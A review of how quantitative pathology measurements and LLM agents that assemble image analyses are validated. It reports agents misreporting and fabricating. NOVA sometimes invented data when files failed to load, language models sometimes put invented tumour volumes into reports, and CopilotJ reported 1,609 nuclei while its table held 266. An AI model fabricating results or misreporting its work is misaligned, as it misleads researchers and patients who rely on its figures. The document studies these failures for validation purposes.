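An analysis can return the same lymphocyte density on every computer and every scanner and still be wrong each time. Checking it means comparing the number with the tissue, which is hard to do with a bare figure such as "1,060 per mm²". That figure depends on which cells the software counted, where it looked, what it divided by and which unit it used, and a mistake in any one of these is enough to spoil it. (A tool must also have measured something in the first place, since language models sometimes write invented tumour volumes into reports.)

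The table lists these parts for four common measurements. Ki-67 is a protein in cells preparing to divide. Doctors use another protein, PD-L1, to help choose immunotherapy for lung cancer.

| Measurement | Object | Region | Denominator | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocyte density | Lymphocytes | Tumour stroma | Area of that stroma | Cells per mm² |
| Ki-67 index | Tumour nuclei with Ki-67 staining | A chosen field or the busiest area | All tumour nuclei there | % |
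| PD-L1 tumour proportion score | Living tumour cells with staining on their membrane | The tumour | All living tumour cells | % |
| Tumour-cell percentage | Tumour cells | The area that will go for genetic testing | All cells with a nucleus | % |

Counts of mitoses, or dividing cells, show why the object and the region need separate tests. The review *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology* lists several things that look like a mitosis, including dying cells, shrunken nuclei and crushed tissue. Pathologists count mitoses only where they are densest, and *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* cites earlier work in which readers often disagreed because they had chosen different areas. Giving the software and the reader the same outline separates the two problems, because any remaining difference must come from which cells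 they count as mitoses. The outlines can then be compared separately.

### Cells found and cells missed

Suppose a pathologist marks every lymphocyte in 2 mm² of stroma and finds 2,000, so the true density is 1,000 per mm². The software marks 2,125 cells, and 1,700 of them match the pathologist's.

*Recall*, another name for sensitivity, is the share of the real cells that the software found: 1,700 / 2,000 = 0.85. *Precision* is the share of the software's marks that are real: 1,700 / 2,125 = 0.80. The F1 score combines them:

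F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82.

F1 answers the question of how well the software finds individual cells. It doesn't answer whether the total is right. The software missed 300 lymphocytes and marked 425 other things, so most of the errors cancel and the density comes out at about 1,063 per mm², only 6% too high. In general,

reported count = true count × recall / precision.

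A detector with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.70 has an F1 of 0.82, but the cell density calculated from its count would be 29% too low. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.50 would give the correct density, even though half of its detections would be false.

False marks and missed lymphocytes don't reliably cancel out, because the model still marks other cells by mistake where lymphocytes are scarce, as in the earlier example of a sparse region. Precision and recall therefore need to be measured separately in sparse and crowded tissue.

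Precision and recall also depend on how far the software's mark can be from the pathologist's and still count as the same cell. Researchers have to choose this distance, and a larger one raises both scores.

### Areas and the width of a pixel

For an outline, the usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two regions overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (first area + second area).

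Dice runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines) and uses the same formula as F1, with pixels in place of cells. Like F1, it can be poor even when the total is right. If the software and the pathologist each outline 2 mm² of stroma but share only 1.6 mm², Dice is 0.80 even though the two areas are equal. The density may still be wrong, because the software has missed 0.4 mm² of stroma and included 0.4 mm² of something else.

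The same boundary error also lowers Dice much more for small objects. If the outline of a round nucleus 28 pixels across is one pixel too wide all the way round, Dice is 0.93 and the area is 15% too large. At half the resolution, the nucleus is 14 pixels across, and the same one-pixel error gives a Dice of 0.87 and an area 31% too large. For a region 4,000 pixels across, the error would have almost no effect on either measure. A Dice of 0.87 could therefore be respectable for nuclei but worrying for stroma.

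A high Dice score does not guarantee a correct count either. If the software merges two touching nuclei into one, nearly every pixel is right but the count is half what it should be. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), which grew out of five international workshops and nine surveys, recommends choosing a metric according to whether the software labels whole images, objects or pixels. Lymphocyte density needs a pixel metric for the stroma and an object metric for the cells. The companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), found that advice on such choices was scattered across an enormous literature and that no review had brought it together.

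Precision, recall, F1 and Dice do not change if the program makes an error when converting pixels to physical units. Suppose the detector works as before, but the last step of the program reads a pixel width of 0.25 µm as 0.50 µm. Each pixel then appears to cover four times its real area, so 2 mm² becomes 8 mm² and the density falls from 1,063 to about 266 per mm².

A plausibility check would reveal this. *Tumour purity assessment with deep learning in colorectal cancer* (Schoenpflug, Chatzipli and colleagues, 2024) reports about 19,000 cells of all kinds per mm² in surgically removed bowel tumours and about 26,000 in small biopsies. With the wrong pixel width, the first figure would have been under 5,000. A more direct test is to measure something of known size on the same scan, such as a ruled calibration slide.

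### Percentages near a cutoff

Calculating the percentage of stained cells doesn't require the pixel width, and the result is still correct if the software misses the same fraction of stained and unstained cells, such as a fifth of each. The percentage is wrong if the software finds a larger fraction of one kind than the other, which is likely when one is dark brown and the other pale blue.

Take 500 tumour cells, of which 100 are positive for Ki-67. The true index is 20%. Software that finds 95% of the positive cells and 80% of the negative ones counts 95 and 320, so it reports

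95 / (95 + 320) = 22.9%.

If "high" means more than 20%, the software wrongly classifies this tumour as high, although it found most cells of both kinds. With these error rates, it would do the same for every tumour with a true index between about 17.4% and 20%.

Counting more cells reduces chance error but not this bias of 2.9 percentage points. With 500 randomly chosen cells and a true index of 20%, the result will vary by about 3.5 points either way. With 2,000 cells, it will vary by about 1.8 points. Because the bias remains, a large count can make a wrong category look more certain.

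### Agreement between two sets of readings

Nobody can mark every cell on hundreds of slides, so most studies compare the software's final number with a pathologist's. The most familiar statistic for this, the correlation coefficient, measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, not whether they are equal. Software that overstates every true value by 10 points still correlates perfectly with the true values.

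The Bland–Altman method looks at the differences themselves. For each tumour, subtract the pathologist's reading from the software's. The mean of these differences is the bias, and the limits of agreement are

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

About 95% of differences should fall between the limits, so they show how far apart two readings of one tumour are likely to be. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of agreement studies used this method. It also notes that the method assumes the bias and spread are constant over the whole range and the differences roughly follow a bell curve. Cell densities often break the first assumption. A detector that counts 6% too many cells is off by 6 cells per mm² in a tumour with 100 per mm² and by 60 in one with 1,000, so percentage differences suit cell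 densities better.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well a method can tell one tumour from another despite its errors. Here it is the share of all variation that comes from real differences between tumours. Of the two main versions, *absolute agreement* counts a constant bias as error, while *consistency* ignores it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a clearly higher consistency ICC indicates a bias.

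This example applies the statistics to software that reads exactly 10 percentage points too high on every tumour in two sets of five. The true values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% in the first set and 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28% in the second.

| Statistic | Tumours from 10% to 50% | Tumours from 20% to 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.17 |
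| Bland–Altman mean difference | 10 points | 10 points |

The software is equally wrong in both sets, but the absolute agreement ICC drops from "good" to very poor because the tumours in the second set are more alike. Including many extreme cases can therefore inflate a study's ICC. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that readers cannot interpret an ICC unless the researchers say which version they used. They also cite a suggested minimum of 30 varied cases and three readers.

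For categories, the usual statistic is kappa, which asks how much better two readers agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Weighted* kappa also accounts for the size of a disagreement. Pathologists score the protein HER2 as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, and the common quadratic weights give a one-step disagreement a penalty of 1, two steps 4 and three steps 9. This is reasonable if a bigger gap does more harm, but it can mislead where a single step decides whether a patient qualifies for a drug.

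Kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. Suppose two readers agree on 94 of 100 tumours. Kappa is 0.88 if each reader calls 50 tumours positive, but 0.37 if each calls only five positive. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms.

### Ki-67: high agreement on easy cases

Tsuneki, Li and Kanavati (2026), in *Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification*, tested software from their company, Medmain, on 20 fields from 20 slides against the median of three pathologists' estimates. The correlation was 0.99 and kappa for three categories was 0.87, but the software had a mean bias of 2.5 points and a mean absolute error of 3.3 points. These figures imply that nearly 90% of the total error lay in one direction, so it was mostly bias rather than random scatter. The team calls the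 bias minimal, which is fair for a tumour with a Ki-67 index of 60% but less so for one at 19%.

The software had to find the tumour nuclei and decide which were stained. Identifying the stained nuclei was easy; a simple colour threshold achieved an AUC of 0.91 in early experiments. The 20 small fields provide little evidence of how well the software finds tumour nuclei on a whole slide, where it must also avoid normal tissue and artefacts.

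In *Ki-67 Proliferation Index in Pulmonary Neuroendocrine Neoplasms* (Teoman, Turkmen Usta and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists each counted about 2,000 cells in the same marked area of each of 63 lung tumours. Two commercial programs then analysed the same areas. The pathologists' ICC was 0.998, partly because the tumours' Ki-67 indices ranged from under 1% to 85%. Among the 13 atypical carcinoids, whose indices ranged only from 11% to 21.5%, the ICC was 0.840. The narrow range probably does not fully explain the lower ICC, because the typical carcinoids had an even narrower range and an ICC of 0.958.

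Both programs agreed well with the pathologists on whether a tumour was low (under 10%), intermediate (10–25%) or high (over 25%), with kappas of 0.877 and 0.827. However, the pathologists placed no tumour between 7.75% and 11% or between 21.5% and 35.2%, so the set contained almost no borderline cases, where a small error can change the category. Even so, judging from the kappas, one program put roughly five tumours in a different category from the pathologists, and the other roughly seven.

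### PD-L1: two programs and six pathologists

Doctors use PD-L1 scores of 1% and 50% as cutoffs when choosing treatment for lung cancer. *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* (Plass, Olteanu et al., 2025) compared six pathologists' median scores on 51 cancers with scores from two commercial programs, Roche's uPath and an application from Visiopharm. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that handles more than two readers.

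| Comparison | All three categories | Under 1% | 1% to under 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six pathologists with one another | 0.662 | 0.558 | 0.574 | 0.873 |
| uPath with the pathologists' median | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.092 | 0.247 |
| Visiopharm with the pathologists' median | 0.551 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.590 |

The pathologists' ICC on the same scans was 0.953, so readers can agree almost perfectly on percentages overall and still disagree about which tumours are below 1%.

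Judging uPath on three categories is a little unfair, because its European certification covers only the 50% cutoff. But even with that cutoff alone, its kappa was only 0.354, against 0.672 for Visiopharm. The lowest kappa for any pathologist, compared with the median of the other five, was 0.794. The margins of error are wide because there were only 51 cases, and each program used scans from a different scanner.

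Plass and colleagues suggest that one cause was the programs' trouble telling living tumour cells from dead ones and from macrophages, immune cells that also carry PD-L1. In their example, the pathologists scored a tumour at 75%, uPath at 45% and Visiopharm at 60%. But wrongly counting stained cells as positive tumour cells would raise the score, because it adds the same number to the numerator and the denominator. The programs must also have missed positive tumour cells or counted too many negative ones. Checking the numerator and the denominator separately would have shown which.

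### HER2: locating the disagreement

A much larger study, *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models* by McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, did make that kind of separation. It ran ten HER2 programs on 1,124 slides from 733 patients with breast cancer. Two programs typically gave the same score on 65.1% of slides (kappa 0.51). The equivalent agreement for three pathologists was 70.4%, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models*.

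The programs agreed very well on which tumours were 3+ (97.3%) but poorly on the faintly stained ones. They also agreed well on the number of invasive cancer cells, with a typical concordance of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. McKelvey and colleagues conclude that the programs mostly found the same cells but scored the staining differently. This is good evidence of where the disagreement arises, but it doesn't show which program is right, because there is no accepted reference standard for low levels of HER2.

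HER2 scoring rules use a cutoff of 10% of tumour cells. In *AI-Assisted HER2 Scoring in Breast Cancer*, Deman, Rasic and colleagues had four readers score 853 slides with and without AI help, and most disagreements were near that cutoff. AI help raised the readers' agreement from 79.8% to 88.6%, but some of that gain could come from readers following the same AI suggestions, whether or not those were correct.

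### Tumour-cell percentage: errors in opposite directions

Genetic tests on a tumour sample generally need at least 20% to 30% tumour cells, or they can miss a mutation. *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates of the tumour cell percentage in 204 lung cancer samples from the Japanese ASTRAL study. The estimates came from the local hospital, a panel of three specialists who settled their differences by discussion, and an algorithm made by NEC.

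| Comparison | ICC | Samples more than 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Local pathologists and panel | 0.588 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm and panel | 0.652 | 17.2% |
| Algorithm and local pathologists | 0.465 | 22.1% |

The local pathologists read higher than the panel in 50.0% of samples and lower in 31.9%. The algorithm read higher than the panel in 31.4% and lower in 49.5%. These opposite tendencies explain why the local pathologists and the algorithm agreed with each other least. In one sample, the local reading was 80%, the panel's was 20% and the algorithm's was 25%.

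The algorithm's lead over the local pathologists is too small to be sure of, since the margins of error overlap. A better argument for it would be that it predicted which genetic tests failed, though there were only five failures. The algorithm and the panel had put all five samples below 30%, while the local pathologists had put four of them at 30% or more. However, all five failures involved RNA, which can degrade for reasons unrelated to the number of tumour cells.

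### Checks that don't rely on a pathologist's estimate

All these studies used pathologists' readings as the reference, and those readings are least reliable near the cutoff, where they matter most. In *High Ki67 expression, HER2 overexpression, and low progesterone receptor levels*, two pathologists counted Ki-67 in 50 early breast cancers and disagreed on whether seven of them were above or below the 20% cutoff.

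**Manual counts on random fields.** Marking individual cells is slower than estimating a percentage, but it shows which cells the software got wrong. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* (Aydın Mericoz, Kulac and Fırat, 2026) judged three pathologists' estimates against manual counts in 50 areas from ten patients. The fields should be selected at random, because people tend to pick clear ones.

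In the running example, 20 random squares, each 0.1 mm wide, would contain about 200 lymphocytes. If the errors are independent, counting these by hand would place the recall between about 0.80 and 0.90, which is precise enough to reveal a bad detector. It wouldn't be enough to confirm a bias as small as a 6% overcount in the total, because the plausible range for that figure would run from about −2% to +15%.

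Staining with an antibody that marks lymphocytes provides a check on the count that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a small dark nucleus. The best method is to wash out the H&E and restain the same section, so that each cell can be checked. A neighbouring section allows only a comparison of totals. The antibody may also miss some of the cells that the scoring guidelines include.

A chemical measurement can play a similar role. In *Multi-institutional evaluation comparing guidance from International Ki67 Working Group*, 21 pathologists scored Ki-67 on sections from 40 breast tumours, while a laboratory measured the amount of Ki-67 protein in alternate sections. The chemical measurement was more consistent, with an ICC of 0.939 against 0.785 for the pathologists, and put more tumours in the high-risk group. It isn't necessarily more accurate, because a measurement of total protein can't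 distinguish dividing tumour cells from dividing immune cells.

**Molecular tumour purity.** A sample's RNA and DNA methylation (chemical tags on the DNA) can be used to estimate its share of tumour cells. Schoenpflug and colleagues compared estimates from both with a pathologist's estimate and with cell counts from the program SoftCTM, using samples from 1,097 patients with bowel cancer.

| Method | Mean tumour percentage |
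|---|---|
| Pathologist's estimate | 35.9% |
| SoftCTM cell count | 58.9% |
| DNA methylation | 62.7% |
| RNA | 79.2% |

The methods were positively correlated (0.59 between SoftCTM and RNA, for example), but their averages differed by up to 43 points. The researchers favour SoftCTM partly because it gives a "more reliable middle ground", but a result that lies between those of two biased methods isn't necessarily accurate. One known reason for the RNA method to read high is that it counts only stromal and immune cells as non-tumour and leaves out other normal cells.

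These differences affect later copy-number calculations. Normal cells have two copies of most chromosomes. If 59% of a sample's cells are tumour cells with three copies, the sample averages 2.59 copies per cell. An analyst who believes the tumour percentage is 36% will calculate 3.64 copies in the tumour, and one who believes it is 79% will calculate 2.75. Low estimates of the tumour percentage therefore exaggerate gains and losses, and high estimates understate them. Schoenpflug and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced SoftCTM's percentage with the pathologist's. This changed 8% of the calls for whole chromosome arms in one group of patients and 15% in another, nearly all towards more gains and losses. Using SoftCTM's percentage from a second section of the same tumour changed under 2% of the calls.

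A molecular check works only if the molecular measurement comes from the same tissue as the image. In the TCGA samples, the two came from different tissue, and the pathologists' estimates had essentially no correlation with the molecular ones. *A deep learning model for molecular label transfer* warns of the same problem in its own comparison with TCGA sequencing.

**Negative controls.** Running the software on tissue that contains none of the target cells measures its false marks directly. In the running example, the 425 false marks are about 213 per mm². That would be about a fifth of a reading of 1,063 per mm², but it would be most of a reading of 250 and make it almost meaningless. Benign tissue is a useful control for tumour markers, because some of the ten HER2 programs scored too high when benign cells had picked up the stain. A negative control can't detect missed cells, so software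 that never marks anything would pass.

The analyst can shift the stromal outline by a few micrometres, or make the detector slightly stricter, and see whether the tumour changes category. If it does, the category depends on a choice that someone else could reasonably have made differently. A stable result could still be wrong, because the software may mistake plasma cells for tumour cells at every setting.

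Such tests need a tolerance that the laboratory sets in advance. *A Guide for the Deployment, Validation, and Accreditation of Clinical Digital Pathology* (2025), from Geneva University Hospitals, recommends writing acceptance criteria into the plan before developing a tool. The correct result of some changes can be predicted. Turning the image through 90 degrees should leave the count almost unchanged, and doubling the pixel width only in the final area calculation should cut the density to exactly a quarter. If the density stays the same, the program is not using the pixel width in the file.

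## Language-model agents that choose and run the analysis tools

A laboratory that has tested a fixed program can use it on the next slide with some confidence. That confidence is harder to get with an agent, because the agent puts together a new analysis for each request. If a researcher asks for the lymphocyte density in a tumour's stroma, for example, the agent picks a segmentation tool, sets its options, writes the code that connects the steps and reports a number. The tools can still miscount cells or mark the wrong region, and the agent can also pick an unsuitable tool, give it the wrong settings or report a number that no tool produced.

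### The agent loop

Vaidya, Meissen and colleagues (2025) describe NOVA, an agent that combines a language model (GPT-4.1 by default), a Python interpreter and 49 tools, which are ready-made Python functions. One tool reads the pixel width and other details from the slide file. Others outline the tissue, compute foundation-model features or train a multiple instance learning classifier. For nuclei, NOVA uses HoVer-Net, the network that Balan and Larson ran on their prostate sections.

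The lymphocyte request would go roughly as follows:

1. NOVA sends the language model the question, the location of the slide file and a description of every tool.
2. The model returns a short plan for the next step and a block of Python code, which might call the tool that reads the pixel width.
3. The interpreter runs the code and adds the output, or the error message, to the text the model receives next.
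4. The model writes another block, perhaps to outline the tissue or segment the nuclei, and the loop repeats.
5. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, or after 20 rounds.

The language model mostly works from the text that the code prints. If HoVer-Net labels half the lymphocytes as something else, the model receives a plausible count and has no particular reason to doubt it. (Some other agents move around the slide and examine regions of it directly.)

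### Ninety questions about breast cancer slides

To test NOVA, the team wrote SlideQuest, a set of 90 questions about breast cancer images from TCGA. A pathologist and a biomedical scientist checked each question. The reference answers come from expert annotations, patient diagnoses, or human-written code.

A program compares each value in the agent's answer file with the reference and usually accepts a number within 15% of it. If the true Ki-67 index were 20%, any answer from 17% to 23% would pass, which is a wide range for a measurement with a cutoff at 20%.

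The table shows average scores over three runs with GPT-4.1. The two comparison systems could write and run Python but had none of NOVA's tools.

| Type of question | Number | Example | One attempt at the code | Up to 20 rounds | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File data | 25 | What share of the tissue takes up more haematoxylin than eosin? | 0.377 | 0.443 | 0.777 |
| Cells | 25 | What percentage of the nuclei are tumour nuclei? | 0.058 | 0.152 | 0.323 |
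| Tissue regions | 25 | Does the shape of tumour nuclei improve a survival prediction? | 0.039 | 0.217 | 0.335 |
| Whole slides | 15 | Do patients with a predicted TP53 mutation survive for less time? | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.472 |
| All questions | 90 | | 0.154 | 0.269 | 0.477 |

A language model that could not run code scored zero on everything, but this result means little because the model could not save the answer file that the scoring requires.

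Removing the tools from NOVA lowered its score to 0.326, and letting the agent search the documentation of the underlying software raised that only to 0.337. Some of the tools' benefit may arise because the same team wrote both the tools and the questions.

Using a newer language model, GPT-5, helped much less, with an overall score of 0.498. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on tissue regions and whole slides, worse on file data (0.708), and about the same on cells (0.346). Vaidya and colleagues attribute many of the errors on cells to HoVer-Net, which would explain why changing the language model made so little difference there. Both models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

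### How NOVA's answers went wrong

The team examined every question on which NOVA scored zero in all three runs and found four types of failure.

Some answers about cells, tissue regions and whole slides were wrong because a tool's output was wrong. In one example, NOVA had to classify a tumour as ductal, lobular or metaplastic from three images. The agent's code had no errors, and it called a suitable tool on each image and added up the scores correctly. But the tumour was metaplastic, and the tool recognised this in only one of the images, so NOVA answered "ductal".

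Other failures came from the framework, most often because its interpreter stops any code that exceeds ten million operations. This limit is meant to prevent endless loops, but it also stopped some long calculations that were correct. The agent often tried again on only part of the data. This is dangerous because a density calculated from a tenth of the stroma looks the same in the final answer as one calculated from all of it.

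NOVA also failed to use tools or data it already had. In one question, it had to find the convexity of a piece of tissue, which compares the tissue's area with the area of the smallest outline that encloses it and has no inward curves. A tool had already supplied this value, but the agent recalculated it and got 0.856, against a reference of 1.196. Vaidya and colleagues say the agent wrongly included holes in the tissue, but that can't be the whole explanation, because excluding them would have made 0.856 even smaller. The agent had divided the tissue's area by the outline's area. Dividing the other way round gives 1.168, within 3% of the reference, so the main problem seems to be that the agent's definition of convexity differed from the one behind the reference. The same mismatch could occur when a researcher asks for "density" without defining it.

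Finally, the agent sometimes made up data when it couldn't load a file, or replaced a tool with a crude rule such as "darker nuclei are cancerous". In the running example, that rule would mislabel many lymphocytes as tumour cells because their nuclei are dark.

Nobody knows how often NOVA fabricated data. SlideQuest checks only the final values, so an invented number within the tolerance gets full credit, and the team reviewed only questions that NOVA consistently failed.

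### Letting the model plan and fixed rules build

Rao, Eastwood and colleagues (2026), in *TIAgent*, give the language model a smaller job. It plans the analysis, but it doesn't write the program.

The system starts from a catalogue of operations, such as loading a slide, segmenting nuclei or filtering cells by type. Each entry lists the inputs and settings the operation needs and the outputs it produces. A language model interprets the request and breaks it into steps with settings, and the user can review and change this plan. The model then matches each step to an entry in the catalogue. Software with fixed rules connects the operations into a graph, checks that the connections and settings are consistent, and runs the graph. If the check fails, a language model tries to repair the plan.

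The team demonstrated this with almost exactly the running example: lymphocyte density in the stroma of a breast tumour. TIAgent produced six steps:

1. Load the slide.
2. Load the models for tissue and nuclei.
3. Segment the tissue and the nuclei.
4. Extract the tumour-associated stroma.
5. Keep only the lymphocytes in it.
6. Calculate their density.

The workflow ran and produced a density map, but the team did not compare the map with a pathologist's count.

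They did test the individual steps, giving each of 14 language models 90 single-operation tasks, five for each of 18 operations. In the table, "fully correct" means the workflow ran with the right operation and settings.

| Language model | Right operation | Right settings | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
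| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.922 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.978 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.956 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.822 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.900 | 0.778 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.722 | 0.589 | 0.578 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.767 | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Falcon3-10B | 0.789 | 0.778 | 0.522 |
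| Gemma3-12B | 0.922 | 0.578 | 0.467 |

The best model got 87 of the 90 tasks right and the next best got 86, so their order could easily be chance.

Choosing an operation was generally easier than setting it up. Gemma3-12B usually picked the right operation but got the settings right only 58% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.2 never picked the wrong operation, so all their errors (four and six tasks, respectively) were in the settings. Settings errors are also harder to notice, because a consistency check can reject a missing input but would accept a wrong pixel width if the value is plausible.

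### Six steps in a row

A success rate of 0.967 sounds high, but the lymphocyte workflow needs six steps. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six are right is

0.967⁶ ≈ 0.82.

So nearly one in five six-step workflows would contain at least one error. Because the estimate comes from only 90 tasks, the true success rate per step could plausibly be anywhere from 0.907 to 0.989, which means between 56% and 94% of workflows would be error-free. For Gemma3-12B, the same calculation gives about 1% error-free.

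This is only an illustration, because Rao and colleagues have not yet tested whole workflows systematically. The real figure could be higher if errors cluster in a few difficult requests, or if the user or the repair step catches some of them. It could also be lower, because each test task came with a clear instruction for one operation, whereas in real use the model has to work out the steps from a vague request.

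Even a fully correct workflow can give the wrong density, because these scores don't measure how well the segmentation models find lymphocytes.

### Whole analyses and repeated runs

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whole analyses, using newer language models than NOVA's. Its 16 tasks were rebuilt from published studies of microscope images. The agent receives the raw images and a biologist's request, chooses its own tools and has to deliver files such as outlines or tables of measurements. A program scores these files from 0 to 1 against reference results. Every agent attempted each task three times.

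Most of the tasks use fluorescent images of cells, and some use 3D images or a series of images over time. In the only H&E task, the agent has to outline every nucleus in ten small images, five of human kidney and five of human pancreas, which cover about 0.2 mm² of tissue in total. The table gives the Dice scores for this task. An agent here is a language model plus a *harness*, the software that passes it messages and runs its code.

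| Harness | Language model | H&E nuclei | Average of all 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2.6 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek Harness | Opus 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek Harness | V4-Flash | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek Harness | V4-Pro | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek Harness | Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek Harness | GLM-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Most of these agents outlined H&E nuclei quite well. At this resolution, outlining a typical nucleus slightly less than two pixels too far out on every side would give a Dice score of 0.87. But Dice barely changes when two touching nuclei merge into one, and the task doesn't require identifying which nuclei are lymphocytes, so it is an easier test than measuring lymphocyte density on a whole slide. GLM-5.1's average of 0.71 could be due to one bad run, since two scores of 0.87 and one of 0.39 would produce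 it.

Scores were much lower on the harder tasks. With the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, none of six agents scored above 0.19 on measuring how nuclear pores assemble, or above 0.05 on counting small protein clusters in three dimensions. Agents designed for biology did no better than general coding agents. A detailed expert protocol hardly changed the average score, although it raised one agent's score on tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the same agent's score on counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because scores also varied considerably between runs with the same setup.

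In 40% of the agent–task pairs, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by more than 0.2. Variation between runs accounted for six times as much variance as the choice of agent. If only each agent's best run on each task were counted, five of the six agents would have been within 0.04 of one another. This selection isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the right answer.

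The obvious source of this variation is that a language model chooses each next word partly at random, but reducing that randomness doesn't eliminate the variation. Vaidya and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at the least random setting and still reported fairly high variance between runs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also reports different results from identical settings in an ordinary data analysis.

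Human analysts also reach different answers to the same question. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested agents on whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards, a question that human analysts had already answered in 29 separate reports. The answer was "yes" in 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agents' analyses. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from vague questions, and defining the region, the cells and the denominator precisely should remove part of it.

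### Good-looking work with a wrong result

If results vary this much, it would help to recognise a bad run by reading it. Pan and colleagues tested whether this is possible by adding a second score for the quality of the process. To produce it, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 read each run's code, figures and reports and marked a checklist. The checklist covers, for example, whether the agent used a method that can separate touching cells and whether it put a scale bar on the figures.

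The process score barely predicted the result. The correlation was 0.29 over all runs and 0.09 after the team excluded runs with a result near zero. Running time was no better a guide. When an agent's three runs disagreed, the longest run was the best in 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

The judge model's own mistakes are one possible reason, so an expert cell biologist marked 20 of the runs without seeing its decisions. The two agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both decided (kappa 0.67). The model was somewhat lenient, passing 27% of the items that the expert failed and failing 7% of those that the expert passed. It was worst at judging the choice and use of tools, where it passed half the items that the expert failed. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the expert about equally well.

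But the expert's process scores did not predict the results either (correlation −0.03). Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the expert gave process scores of 0.74 to 0.82 to five runs with results below 0.1.

The checklist is probably part of the problem. According to the expert, the runs failed 4% of the critical items but 44% of the minor ones, such as drafting figure legends, so the process score partly measured presentation. A shorter list, limited to choices that can change the numerical result, might work better.

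*ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which an AI reviewer had a similar blind spot. It judged 86% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound, yet their conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts.

An agent's run can fail even when the process looks fine, as happened with CopilotJ, which operates the image program Fiji. It had to count bright protein clusters in the nuclei of cultured cells to help determine how mutations change the clusters. The 27 image stacks showed cells with one of three versions of a cancer protein.

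CopilotJ ran its analysis, saved a picture of the outlined nuclei for every stack, and reported that it had measured 1,609 nuclei. The judge gave the process 0.71, but the result scored 0.00.

| | Agent's table | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclei | 266 | 2,062 |
| Clusters, original protein | 94 | 36 |
| Clusters, one mutant | 199 | 23 |
| Clusters, double mutant | 29 | 12 |

The agent's final check counted nuclei in a different intermediate result from the one it delivered, so the report listed 1,609 nuclei but the table contained 266. The agent had also merged neighbouring nuclei, which probably explains why each "nucleus" contained so many clusters. In the reference, the single mutant has fewer clusters than the original protein, but in the agent's table it has twice as many, so the biological conclusion is reversed.

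Comparing the table's row count with the number in the report would have caught the first mistake. The agent never opened the saved pictures, and a person who did would probably have spotted the second mistake.

Codex, another agent, failed the same task less obviously. It used a standard method and put the three proteins in the right order, and its counts per image had a correlation of 0.85 with the reference. But it found an average of 1.2 clusters per nucleus for the original protein, where the reference has 36. Its threshold had discarded the dense clusters, and Codex had never checked that threshold against the images.

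### Safeguards and their limits

A fixed catalogue of tools, like TIAgent's, is a sensible start because the agent can't run an operation that doesn't exist, and people can test each tool in advance. *CellDX AI Autopilot* (2026) applies a similar approach to training slide classifiers. It gives a general-purpose agent a set of structured skills with guardrails and default settings, so the agent needs no knowledge of pathology. NOVA's results without its tools also suggest that tested tools work better than code the agent writes itself.

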